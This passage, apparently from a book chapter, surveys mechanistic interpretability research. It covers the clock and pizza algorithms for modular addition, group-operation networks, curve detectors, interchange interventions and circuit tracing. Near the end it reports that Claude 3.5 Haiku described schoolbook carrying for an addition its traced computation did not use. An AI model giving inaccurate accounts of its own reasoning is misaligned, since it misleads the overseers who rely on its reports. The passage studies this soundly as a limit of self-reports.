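For some very small networks, researchers have gone beyond finding parts that affect the answer and have proposed the whole procedure from input to answer. They most often study addition modulo *p*, in which the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. With *p* = 12, for example, 5 + 9 is 2. Networks can learn this task perfectly, but researchers still disagree about how they do it.

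### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it couldn't add the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. This delayed success is called grokking. To explain it, the team first had to find out what the network had learned.

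They proposed that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. Researchers now call this procedure the clock.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle, and calculates the position of the sum with two formulas from school trigonometry:

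cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 150 and 270 degrees, the cosines are −0.87 and 0, and the sines are 0.5 and −1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the values for 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*a* + *b* − *c*). The right answer scores 1 and the others score less.

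With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles. On each circle it multiplies all the angles by a different whole number, called the frequency, so answers close together on one circle are far apart on another. It then adds up the scores from all the circles, and only the right answer scores high on every circle.

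Nanda and colleagues looked for this procedure at every stage of the network. The positions it gave to the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading to the output matched cosines and sines at those five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. The functions cos(*a* + *b*) and sin(*a* + *b*) explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the activations along the directions given by these weights. The scores predicted by the procedure explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores.

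The ablation results were consistent with this. The network performed much worse when any one of the five frequencies was removed from its output, but removing everything else cut its loss (a measure of error) by 70 per cent.

This evidence goes well beyond a match between a model and behaviour, and the team described the network as fully reverse engineered. But much of the evidence would look the same for any procedure that places numbers on circles and uses a few frequencies, and nobody had yet proposed another such procedure to compare with the clock.

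### The pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues proposed one in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply because the weight it gives to one number can depend on the other. In the rest, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. Fixed attention can only add, so it can't compute the products in the clock's formulas. These networks still learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

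Zhong's team worked out that a network with fixed attention could average the two positions instead. On the 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 5 and 9 lies inside the circle, at 210 degrees and 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. They named the procedure the pizza because it divides the inside of the circle into slices, with one opposite pair for each answer.

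Doubling also gives the same answer whether the midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, as it usually does, or in exactly the opposite direction. For example, the numbers 1 and 11 are at 30 and 330 degrees, which average 180, but their midpoint is near the 12, at 0 degrees. Doubling 180 gives 360, which is the same direction as 0, so the answer is 0 either way.

A network can double an angle *t* without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Two units that turn negative numbers into zero can produce an absolute value if they receive opposite inputs. When *t* is 210 degrees, the difference is 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37. The same difference for an angle 45 degrees smaller is 0.97 − 0.26 = 0.71, which approximates sin 2*t*. The point (0.37, 0.71) lies at about 63 degrees, close enough to the exact answer of 60 degrees to pick out 2 o'clock.

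The pizza algorithm fails on 3 + 9. These numbers are at 90 and 270 degrees, opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. The same happens with 2 + 8 and 4 + 10, although the three sums have different answers, so this circle carries no information about the sum for these pairs. The clock algorithm still works on 3 + 9 because it adds the angles, and 90 and 270 add up to 360.

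This failure makes the pizza recognisable inside the network. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((*a* − *b*)/2)|, and the pizza multiplies all its scores by that distance. Its score for the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while the clock's is always the same. These four sums all equal 2 on the 12-hour dial.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
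|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

A network that uses the pizza algorithm can still get every answer right because it has several circles, so someone who saw only the answers would not notice that one circle fails for some pairs of numbers. One of Zhong's networks used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When two numbers are 26 apart, their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two.

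### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues measured the signature with a quantity they called distance irrelevance. It compares how much the network's score for the right answer varies among pairs whose two numbers are the same distance apart with how much it varies across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the distance between the numbers accounts for nearly all the variation, as in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for their example network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

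They also measured how nudging the stored position of either number changed the scores. In the pizza algorithm, only the average of the positions matters, so nudging one number has the same effect as nudging the other. In the clock algorithm, the effect of nudging one number depends on the position of the other. On a scale where 1 means the two effects always point the same way, the value was 0.99 for the fixed-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

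Then they removed circles. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances. With three, it got 91.4 per cent right and the ordinary network got all of them right.

On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. If the researchers had tried only the clock, they might have mistaken the network for a slightly noisy clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) note in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in the other, even without noise. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence until we know how much a wrong formula would explain. The 95 per cent that Nanda's team reported is high enough, because the clock formula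 could explain only about 81 per cent of the variation in a pure pizza's scores, but the team couldn't have known that they had to beat that figure.

Neither measurement is perfect. In an ideal clock the right answer always gets the same score, so there would be no variation for distance irrelevance to measure. The value of 0.85 came from the score varying with the sum itself, which Zhong's team hadn't predicted. They guessed that this happened because the last step of the clock was imprecise.

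Their most direct evidence for the pizza algorithm came from a simpler network without attention, where they could follow the calculation through the weights. The network used 44 hidden units for one circle. When they fed in positions from one trip around the circle and combined these units' outputs as the network does, the result went through two full waves. Two waves per trip means the angle is doubled, so they found the doubling in the weights instead of inferring it from the scores.

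They also found extra circles in the fixed-attention network that work best on exactly the pairs where the main circles fail. Removing one of these from a network at an early stage of training lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent, but removing all of them from the fully trained network left accuracy at 99.7 per cent. Zhong's team suspect that the extra circles formed early to correct the main circles' mistakes and later lost most of their function.

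### What decides which one a network learns

To find out when each procedure appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza procedure, and those with a lot mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before most of them learned the clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable but improving attention less, since attention still gives each number a single weight.

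A network's architecture makes the clock or the pizza more likely but does not determine which one it learns. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports that it took several tries to get a very wide network with fully ordinary attention to learn something that met the paper's definition of a pizza. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The paper also suggests that some networks may use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another.

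Most of the networks that Zhong's team trained clearly fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed the team's test for arranging the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. Anyone who analysed a single network that fitted one of the descriptions and assumed that the rest worked the same way would probably have been wrong.

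The training method also affects how many neurons carry out a procedure. Sager and colleagues trained small networks without attention on addition modulo 31. During training, some neurons normally receive a much stronger learning signal than others. When they made the signals equally strong, the calculation spread from the equivalent of about 154 neurons to about 254, out of 256 in the layer. Accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent, and in tests they found the same wave-based procedure in both kinds of network.

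The more spread-out networks were also less impaired when the researchers deleted neurons at random. An ablation experiment could therefore make the same neuron seem vital in one network and dispensable in another, even if both use the same algorithm.

### One computation or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the difference between the clock and the pizza had been exaggerated. They proposed that both are versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old method from number theory for finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

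This needs a modulus that splits into factors, as 91 splits into 7 × 13, but the moduli 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken et al. suggest that networks use an approximate version. A neuron with a given frequency responds to a run of neighbouring positions on that frequency's circle, which narrows the answer to the numbers at those positions. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it to other sets, and the right answer is the number that all the sets share.

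They support this with two predictions. First, if networks combine sets in this way, the number of frequencies they need should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus adds a fixed number of frequencies. They found this in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. Second, when the modulus has factors, networks should more often learn frequencies that use those factors. For example, a neuron with frequency 11 on a dial of 66 completes one full wave every six numbers, so it tracks the exact remainder after division by 6. The networks did learn such frequencies more often.

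However, part of the evidence follows almost automatically from the definitions. Any neuron that receives a wave as input and turns negative values into zero will respond to runs of neighbouring positions, so finding that the neurons pick out such sets adds little once researchers know that they receive waves. The preference for factors of 66 is better evidence, because a network could use waves without having that preference.

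McCracken and colleagues also accept that very different circuits, such as the clock and the pizza, could carry out their abstract algorithm. Similarly, both of the child's ways of adding 2 and 6 are "counting on", but that description can't explain why one takes longer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also work the same way in detail. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. In each, they recorded the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency, for every pair of numbers. In both networks, these inputs formed points that filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza algorithm. If the clock network had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum should have fallen on the same point of a circle.

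The team explain this with a formula for each neuron's input:

cos(*a* + *φ*) + cos(*b* + *ψ*)

Here *φ* and *ψ* are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal, the formula can be rewritten as

(cos *a* + cos *b*) cos *φ* − (sin *a* + sin *b*) sin *φ*

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so all these neurons together receive only the midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons receive the separate positions of both numbers, which together form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were usually close to equal with either kind of attention, but not when a network without attention received the two numbers side by side. The team conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

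If they are right, Nanda's team had good evidence for the first and last steps of the clock but were wrong about the middle. That could easily happen, because a network can start with circles and end with the right scores whether it multiplies or averages in between.

But sharing one stage doesn't make two mechanisms the same. The disc describes only what the neurons receive. Zhong's two networks differed greatly in how their scores depended on distance, and a disc in both doesn't explain why. The nudging experiment is also hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. If only the sum of the two positions mattered, nudging either number should have had the same effect, but in the clock network it didn't. Moisescu-Pareja's team could reply that a nudge moves a number to a position that no actual input number occupies, so the network may respond in a way it never does in normal use. The evidence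 so far supports a shared step better than a single shared algorithm.

Sager and colleagues ran tests that ruled out the pizza in their networks. That would have been good evidence for the clock when the clock was the only known alternative. It is weaker evidence now, because their networks receive the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus.

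*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives three designs for a network that adds numbers, using smooth waves, square waves or both. All three provably reach perfect accuracy as the network gets wider, so perfect accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which kind of wave a trained network uses.

### From dials to card shuffles

Addition modulo *p* is an example of a mathematical group, a set of things that can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group. Doing two shuffles in a row has the same result as a single shuffle, but unlike with addition, the order usually matters. Researchers have also trained networks to combine shuffles, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

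*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock algorithm to all such groups. A representation of a group assigns each shuffle a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. The clock's rotations are a simple case, since turning by 150 degrees and then by 270 has the same effect as turning by 60.

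On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles. It then scores each possible answer by how close the two shuffles, followed by the reverse of that answer, come to having no effect. In one representation, the score is the number of cards that end up where they started. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong answer scores at most 3, because if four cards are back in place, the fifth must be too.

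Chughtai's team found patterns from representation theory in the networks' weights and outputs, and used ablations to check them. The representations a network learned varied between training runs, but the team could still describe all the networks as using one general algorithm.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied similar networks trained on shuffles and described a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, which are sets of shuffles that have something in common, such as the 24 of the 120 shuffles that move the top card to fifth place.

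To see how cosets could give the answer, suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth. The combined shuffle must then move the top card to fifth place, which leaves 24 possible answers. Following the second card in the same way leaves 6, the third leaves 2, and the fourth leaves 1, so the answer can be found without multiplying matrices.

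Evidence about outputs can't decide between these accounts in the card example. If a network gives each possible answer one point for every card in the right place, the right answer scores 5 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3. The matrices give the same scores as this count for all 120 answers. An ablation that keeps only this pattern in the output will leave the network working whichever account is correct. As with serial and parallel memory search, researchers have to look at the steps between input and output.

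McCracken and colleagues say that Stander's team refuted the claim that networks generally use the representation algorithm. McCracken's team is not neutral, since it built its own theory on cosets, and the representation and coset accounts may be closer than "refuted" suggests.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the two explanations. They describe the network using a *ρ*-set, a set of arrows that the matrices of a representation *ρ* swap with one another. For a pack of five cards, the set could be five arrows, one for each place in the pack. The matrix for a shuffle that moves the top card to third place also moves the first arrow onto the third. A neuron that detects whether the first arrow lands on the third uses the representation, and it also detects a coset, because the 24 shuffles that move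 the arrow there form one. Both earlier teams would have found something real in such a network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also wanted a stricter test than explained variation or ablation, so they used their explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof has to take less work than that, which is possible only by relying on regularities that the explanation describes.

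The card scores show how such a proof can work. In an ideal network, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3. Suppose a researcher can prove from the weights that each of the real network's scores is off by less than 1. Then the right answer always scores more than 4 and every wrong answer scores less than 4, so she knows the network is right on every pair without testing them all. If she can prove only that the scores are off by at most 1.2, she has no guarantee, even though the network may never make a mistake.

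On shuffles of five objects, the team's proofs guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for fewer than half of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This suggests that those explanations left out something about how the weights produce the scores, although both had seemed well supported. The new explanation may not apply to the other networks, or it may apply but the proof allows for larger errors than those networks make.

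A proof of this kind would also catch some errors that explained variation can miss, because explained variation is an average and a proof has to allow for the worst case. For example, the clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in an ideal pizza's scores, but for two numbers on opposite sides of the dial it predicts a score of 1 where the pizza gives 0. However, a proof can't establish that an explanation is the only correct one, because a different description of the same weights might lead to an equally good guarantee.

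## Matching hypothesised algorithms to a network's parts

Researchers can combine the analytic and synthetic strategies in either order. They can find the important parts of a network and then work out which algorithm those parts implement, or propose an algorithm and then look for parts that match it. The clock and pizza algorithms came from small networks that did only one kind of sum. An earlier attempt, from 2020 and 2021, involved InceptionV1, a network that Google had trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds.

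### A curve detector written by hand

A team at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying single neurons in InceptionV1 and similar networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to curved edges, each most strongly at a different angle. Nobody had trained the network to find curves, so the team wanted to know whether these neurons really detect them and, if so, how.

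In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested ten of the neurons, all in the same layer. For each neuron, a program adjusted an image to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the result was always a curve. Many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks, which could have meant that it detected clocks. Tracing its responses to neurons in the previous layer showed that the curves in the pictures were responsible. Simple drawings of curves also raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

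One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total activation. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that he had missed. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could change the neurons' activation by several standard deviations.

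To learn how the neurons detect curves, the team traced their connections back towards the image. The weights from one earlier detector of small curves, for example, were strongly positive along the line of a larger curve, so the later neuron responds most when small curves join to form a larger one. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe it briefly. The first layers detect edges, later ones combine edges into lines and small curves, and the last combines those into larger curves.

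To check this description, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a second network. Instead of training it, they wrote a short program that set its weights as the description required. They then gave both networks the same drawings. Across a range of angles and radii, the hand-made neurons responded much as the learned ones did.

### Was the copy a severe test?

Kästner and Crook argue that the copy was a "sufficiently severe test" of the team's hypothesis about how the circuit works. They take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes such a test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Rabiza also treats the copy as evidence that the team had divided the circuit up correctly.

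The test was severe if the hypothesis is only that these operations are enough to detect curves, because someone who set thousands of weights from a muddled description would probably get neurons that responded to nothing in particular. In this respect, the copy resembles Racker and Stoeckenius's vesicles, which were built from a few parts and made ATP.

Comparing the copy's responses with the original's was a weaker test of the hypothesis that InceptionV1 detects curves in this way. There may be several ways to build curves out of edges, and a competent copy of any of them should respond to drawings of curves, so the comparison could not distinguish the actual mechanism from another that works. The team's earlier reading of the original's weights gave better evidence, although Olah and colleagues say that they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do. The copy also lacked the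 original's tolerance for different colours and textures, so some of the weights the team left out may matter for that.

The team could have made the comparison stricter by damaging both networks in the same way. For example, if they had silenced the detectors of nearly vertical lines in each, the description would have predicted which curves the original should detect less well, and by how much. An algorithm that combined the lines differently would probably fail on different curves.

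The copy also passed even though the team's list of parts was incomplete. At some angles, none of the neurons they had identified responded strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features that respond to curves at several of the missing angles. Each feature was spread over several neurons, so nobody could have found it by examining neurons one at a time. One neuron had puzzled the original team because it responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. With stronger pressure to keep few features active, the feature for both angles weakened and the other two strengthened.

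Gorton describes this as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic survey. Features from an autoencoder also need more evidence than a convincing appearance. But these features are more believable than most because they complete a pattern that researchers already had good reason to expect. The hand-made copy could not have revealed the omission, because the team built it from the parts they already knew about.

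### Predicting the result of a swap

A researcher who starts with a proposed algorithm can test it with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher specifies which step of the algorithm a part of the network carries out, then uses the algorithm to predict exactly what the network should answer when that part's activations are replaced with those from another input.

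Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that it adds *x* and *y* first and stores the result in a certain group of units. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 6, 5 and records the activations of those units. She then runs it on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the units' activations with the recorded ones. If the units hold *x* + *y*, they now contain 10 instead of 3, and the network should add *z*, which is 3, and answer 13 rather than 6 or 15. Other hypotheses about the same units predict other answers.

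| What the units hold | Value on 4, 6, 5 | Predicted answer on 1, 2, 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| *x* + *z* | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | – | 6 |

She has to choose the inputs with care, because if she had recorded the activations on 4, 5, 6 instead, the first three hypotheses would all have predicted 12. Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

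The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a network at a simpler level if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables that respects interventions. In the example, the map converts the units' activations to a number. A researcher can change the units, let the network finish and read off the answer, or she can use the map to find the corresponding change in the algorithm and let the algorithm finish. For the map to respect interventions, both methods must always give the same answer.

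This is a much stricter requirement than matching the network's ordinary behaviour. Every correct way of adding three numbers gives 6 for 1, 2 and 3, but different orders of adding predict different answers after a swap. Sternberg could have used a similar test if he had been able to change what was in a student's memory halfway through a search. Even so, the test establishes only that one map and one algorithm fit, not how many others would fit as well.

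### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network's behaviour. They distinguish two ways of finding an explanation, which correspond closely to the analytic and synthetic strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. In "what-then-where", she proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for parts that match it. Méloux's team applied both to networks small enough to check the possible circuits one by one.

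Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

The team first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for logical operations that fitted the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total for the network's six hidden neurons.

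One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, since it is on when at least one input is 1. If she counts only activations above 1.5 as "on", the same neuron computes AND. Both interpretations are consistent with everything the neuron does, and each can be part of a different account of the whole circuit.

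When the team started with algorithms, they tried only two candidates. Both passed interchange interventions with 100 per cent accuracy, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. The strict test therefore did not show which of the two algorithms the network used, or where.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the team increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one match with an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number no longer clearly fell after four functions.

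These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they involve the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out, so a circuit and a slightly larger version of it can count as two. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the team added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A task with more varied inputs should rule out more explanations.

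The circuits also passed an easier test than the algorithms did. Each circuit can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, but the intact network may not rely on it, in which case it is only a possible mechanism. Experiments on the intact network might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. The team did test the two algorithms by intervening on the intact network, but this eliminated neither, because both got perfect scores.

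The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and examined its last few layers as if they were a separate network. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced its output. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to XOR, although the layers they examined were again tiny.

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why an account should be false because it involves one more neuron than its rival. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each helps people to predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change an output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps the network takes. Williams and colleagues say that accounts of nerve cells and ion channels can both be true because they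 describe different levels. The explanations that Méloux's team compared can't be reconciled this way, because the team deliberately chose explanations at the same level.

### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions can swap a variable even if the network spreads it over many neurons. A researcher first converts the activations into a new set of numbers, one of which is supposed to be the variable. She then swaps that number and converts everything back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the conversion an alignment map. It has to be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated it can be.

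Sutter and colleagues prove that, without such a limit, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations in the layer. Another is that each possible answer results from some setting of those activations.

The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why this is enough. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the pattern for 4, 6, 5, calculate 4 + 6 itself and output the result as a variable called *x* + *y*. After the swap, the map has to convert the new numbers back into activations, and it can be built to produce activations that make the network output 13. The network then appears to have added *x* and *y* first, although the map did that addition.

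Anderson's argument about mental images relied on a similar construction. In both cases, a powerful enough translation can contain the mechanism the researcher claims to have found.

Sutter's team also demonstrated the problem in practice, using the task in which a language model has to work out that John gave the apple to Mary. With complicated maps, the algorithm for this task scored 100 per cent on language models whose weights were still random. It could also be matched to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task either. In another task, a network is given two pairs of objects and has to detect when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Earlier researchers had found that the proposed algorithms fitted the network's first layer best, but the difference between layers disappeared when Sutter's team used more complicated maps.

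A researcher can rule out the random models by checking that a network does the task before she looks for an algorithm inside it. The formal definition of causal abstraction requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers. But this check won't help her choose between algorithms for a trained network, because every correct algorithm gives the same answers as the network, and a complicated enough map could make any of them pass the swaps too.

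### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which add and subtract multiples of the activations. For example, the direction (1, 1) in two units corresponds to the sum of their activations. A linear map can't look up an input and calculate an arbitrary function of it, so Sutter's result no longer applies.

However, a network may not store everything in a form that a linear map can find. Suppose two units are both 1 or both −1 when the answer to some question is "yes", and have opposite signs when it is "no". No single direction separates the two cases, but a later layer could easily use the difference. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored in non-linear ways. Their dilemma is that researchers may miss part of the mechanism if they allow only linear maps, but can find whatever they look for if they allow any map. Sutter's team know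 of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

Linear maps can also fit more than one algorithm to the same network. For example, a network might hold *x*, *y* and *z* in three units and add all three in a single step in a fourth. When the input is 1, 2, 3, a researcher can change the first two units so that they total 10, as they do when the input is 4, 6, 5. The network will then output 13, just as it would if it had added *x* and *y* first. If she instead changes the last two units so that they total 11, it will output 12, as if it had added *y* and *z* first. Both hypotheses pass every swap with a simple linear map, although the network doesn't add in either order.

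Researchers can use more powerful maps cautiously by measuring how much power a match requires. Sutter and colleagues found that, as a language model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match with the algorithm. A random network needs a complicated map because the map must supply what the network lacks. If a simple map works on the trained network but not on a random copy, training has probably produced something like the algorithm in the network. This comparison is the same kind of control as the random baselines for autoencoders, and it seems more informative than accuracy alone.

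Others want the match to extend to new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that questions about what a system computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. For example, a researcher could fit her map on sums of numbers below 50 and then test it on larger numbers. A map that only stored the answers for the inputs it was fitted on would fail. However, the test is weak if the new cases resemble the old ones, and a linear map that supports the wrong order of addition would pass it easily.

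Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so that researchers have to show why the parts they left out don't matter. That would help with the circuits that work only in isolation. It would also have forced the curve researchers to address their many small weights.

### Tracing a language model through a replacement

These methods are hard to apply to a large language model because nobody can list the algorithms it might use. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe a method called circuit tracing that starts with the parts instead (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

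The first step is to train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP blocks' outputs rather than reconstruct its own inputs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The original model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.

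For a model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the replacement agree exactly with the original. They also keep the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between words. With the corrections and attention patterns fixed, each feature affects later ones linearly, so the researchers can draw a graph of which features contributed to the answer and by how much.

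The corrections guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. The features might produce the right output through different steps. For example, the original might compute one property in layer 3 and use it to compute a second in layer 5. If the two properties nearly always occur together, a single feature in layer 3 could contribute both and skip the second step. The graph would then show a direct connection that the original doesn't have. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

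The researchers therefore test the graph by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then used that to reach Austin. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity from California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the hypothesis predicted a specific wrong answer, as in an interchange intervention. It is weaker evidence about how many steps come before and after it. The team also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

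The same researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, and had features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, whose sum must end in 5. Together the two paths are enough to identify the answer. If the estimate limits the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

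When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph contained no such carrying step. The explanation probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right answers. Nothing in training requires the model's explanation to match how it computes the answer.

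Sternberg had a similar reason to distrust his students when they said they were silently repeating the digits. In both cases, a report about the method is another behaviour to explain, and the mechanism that produces it may differ from the one that does the task. The graph could also be wrong, since it describes the replacement model and might leave out a carrying step that the original model takes. But the researchers can test the graph by changing the model's activations, while an explanation's fluency gives them no comparable reason to trust it.

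### A hypothesis from cognitive science

Researchers can also take hypotheses from theories of the human mind, such as the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that many specialised processes run in the mind at the same time, mostly without access to one another's results. Only a few items at a time can enter a shared workspace, and whatever is in it becomes available to all the processes. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues tested the workspace hypothesis by intervention.

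Interventions are a good way to test this hypothesis because a workspace should affect many tasks. If a network holds "France" in a workspace, swapping it for "Japan" should change the network's answers about the capital, the language and the food. That result alone would be weak evidence, because every later layer in a transformer can read the working memory, so many ordinary representations of France could have equally wide effects. The theory's predictions about limits are more distinctive. Adding one item to a full workspace should push another out, and disabling the workspace should disrupt tasks that combine several results but spare routine ones, such as finishing a familiar phrase.

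## Models of human cognition

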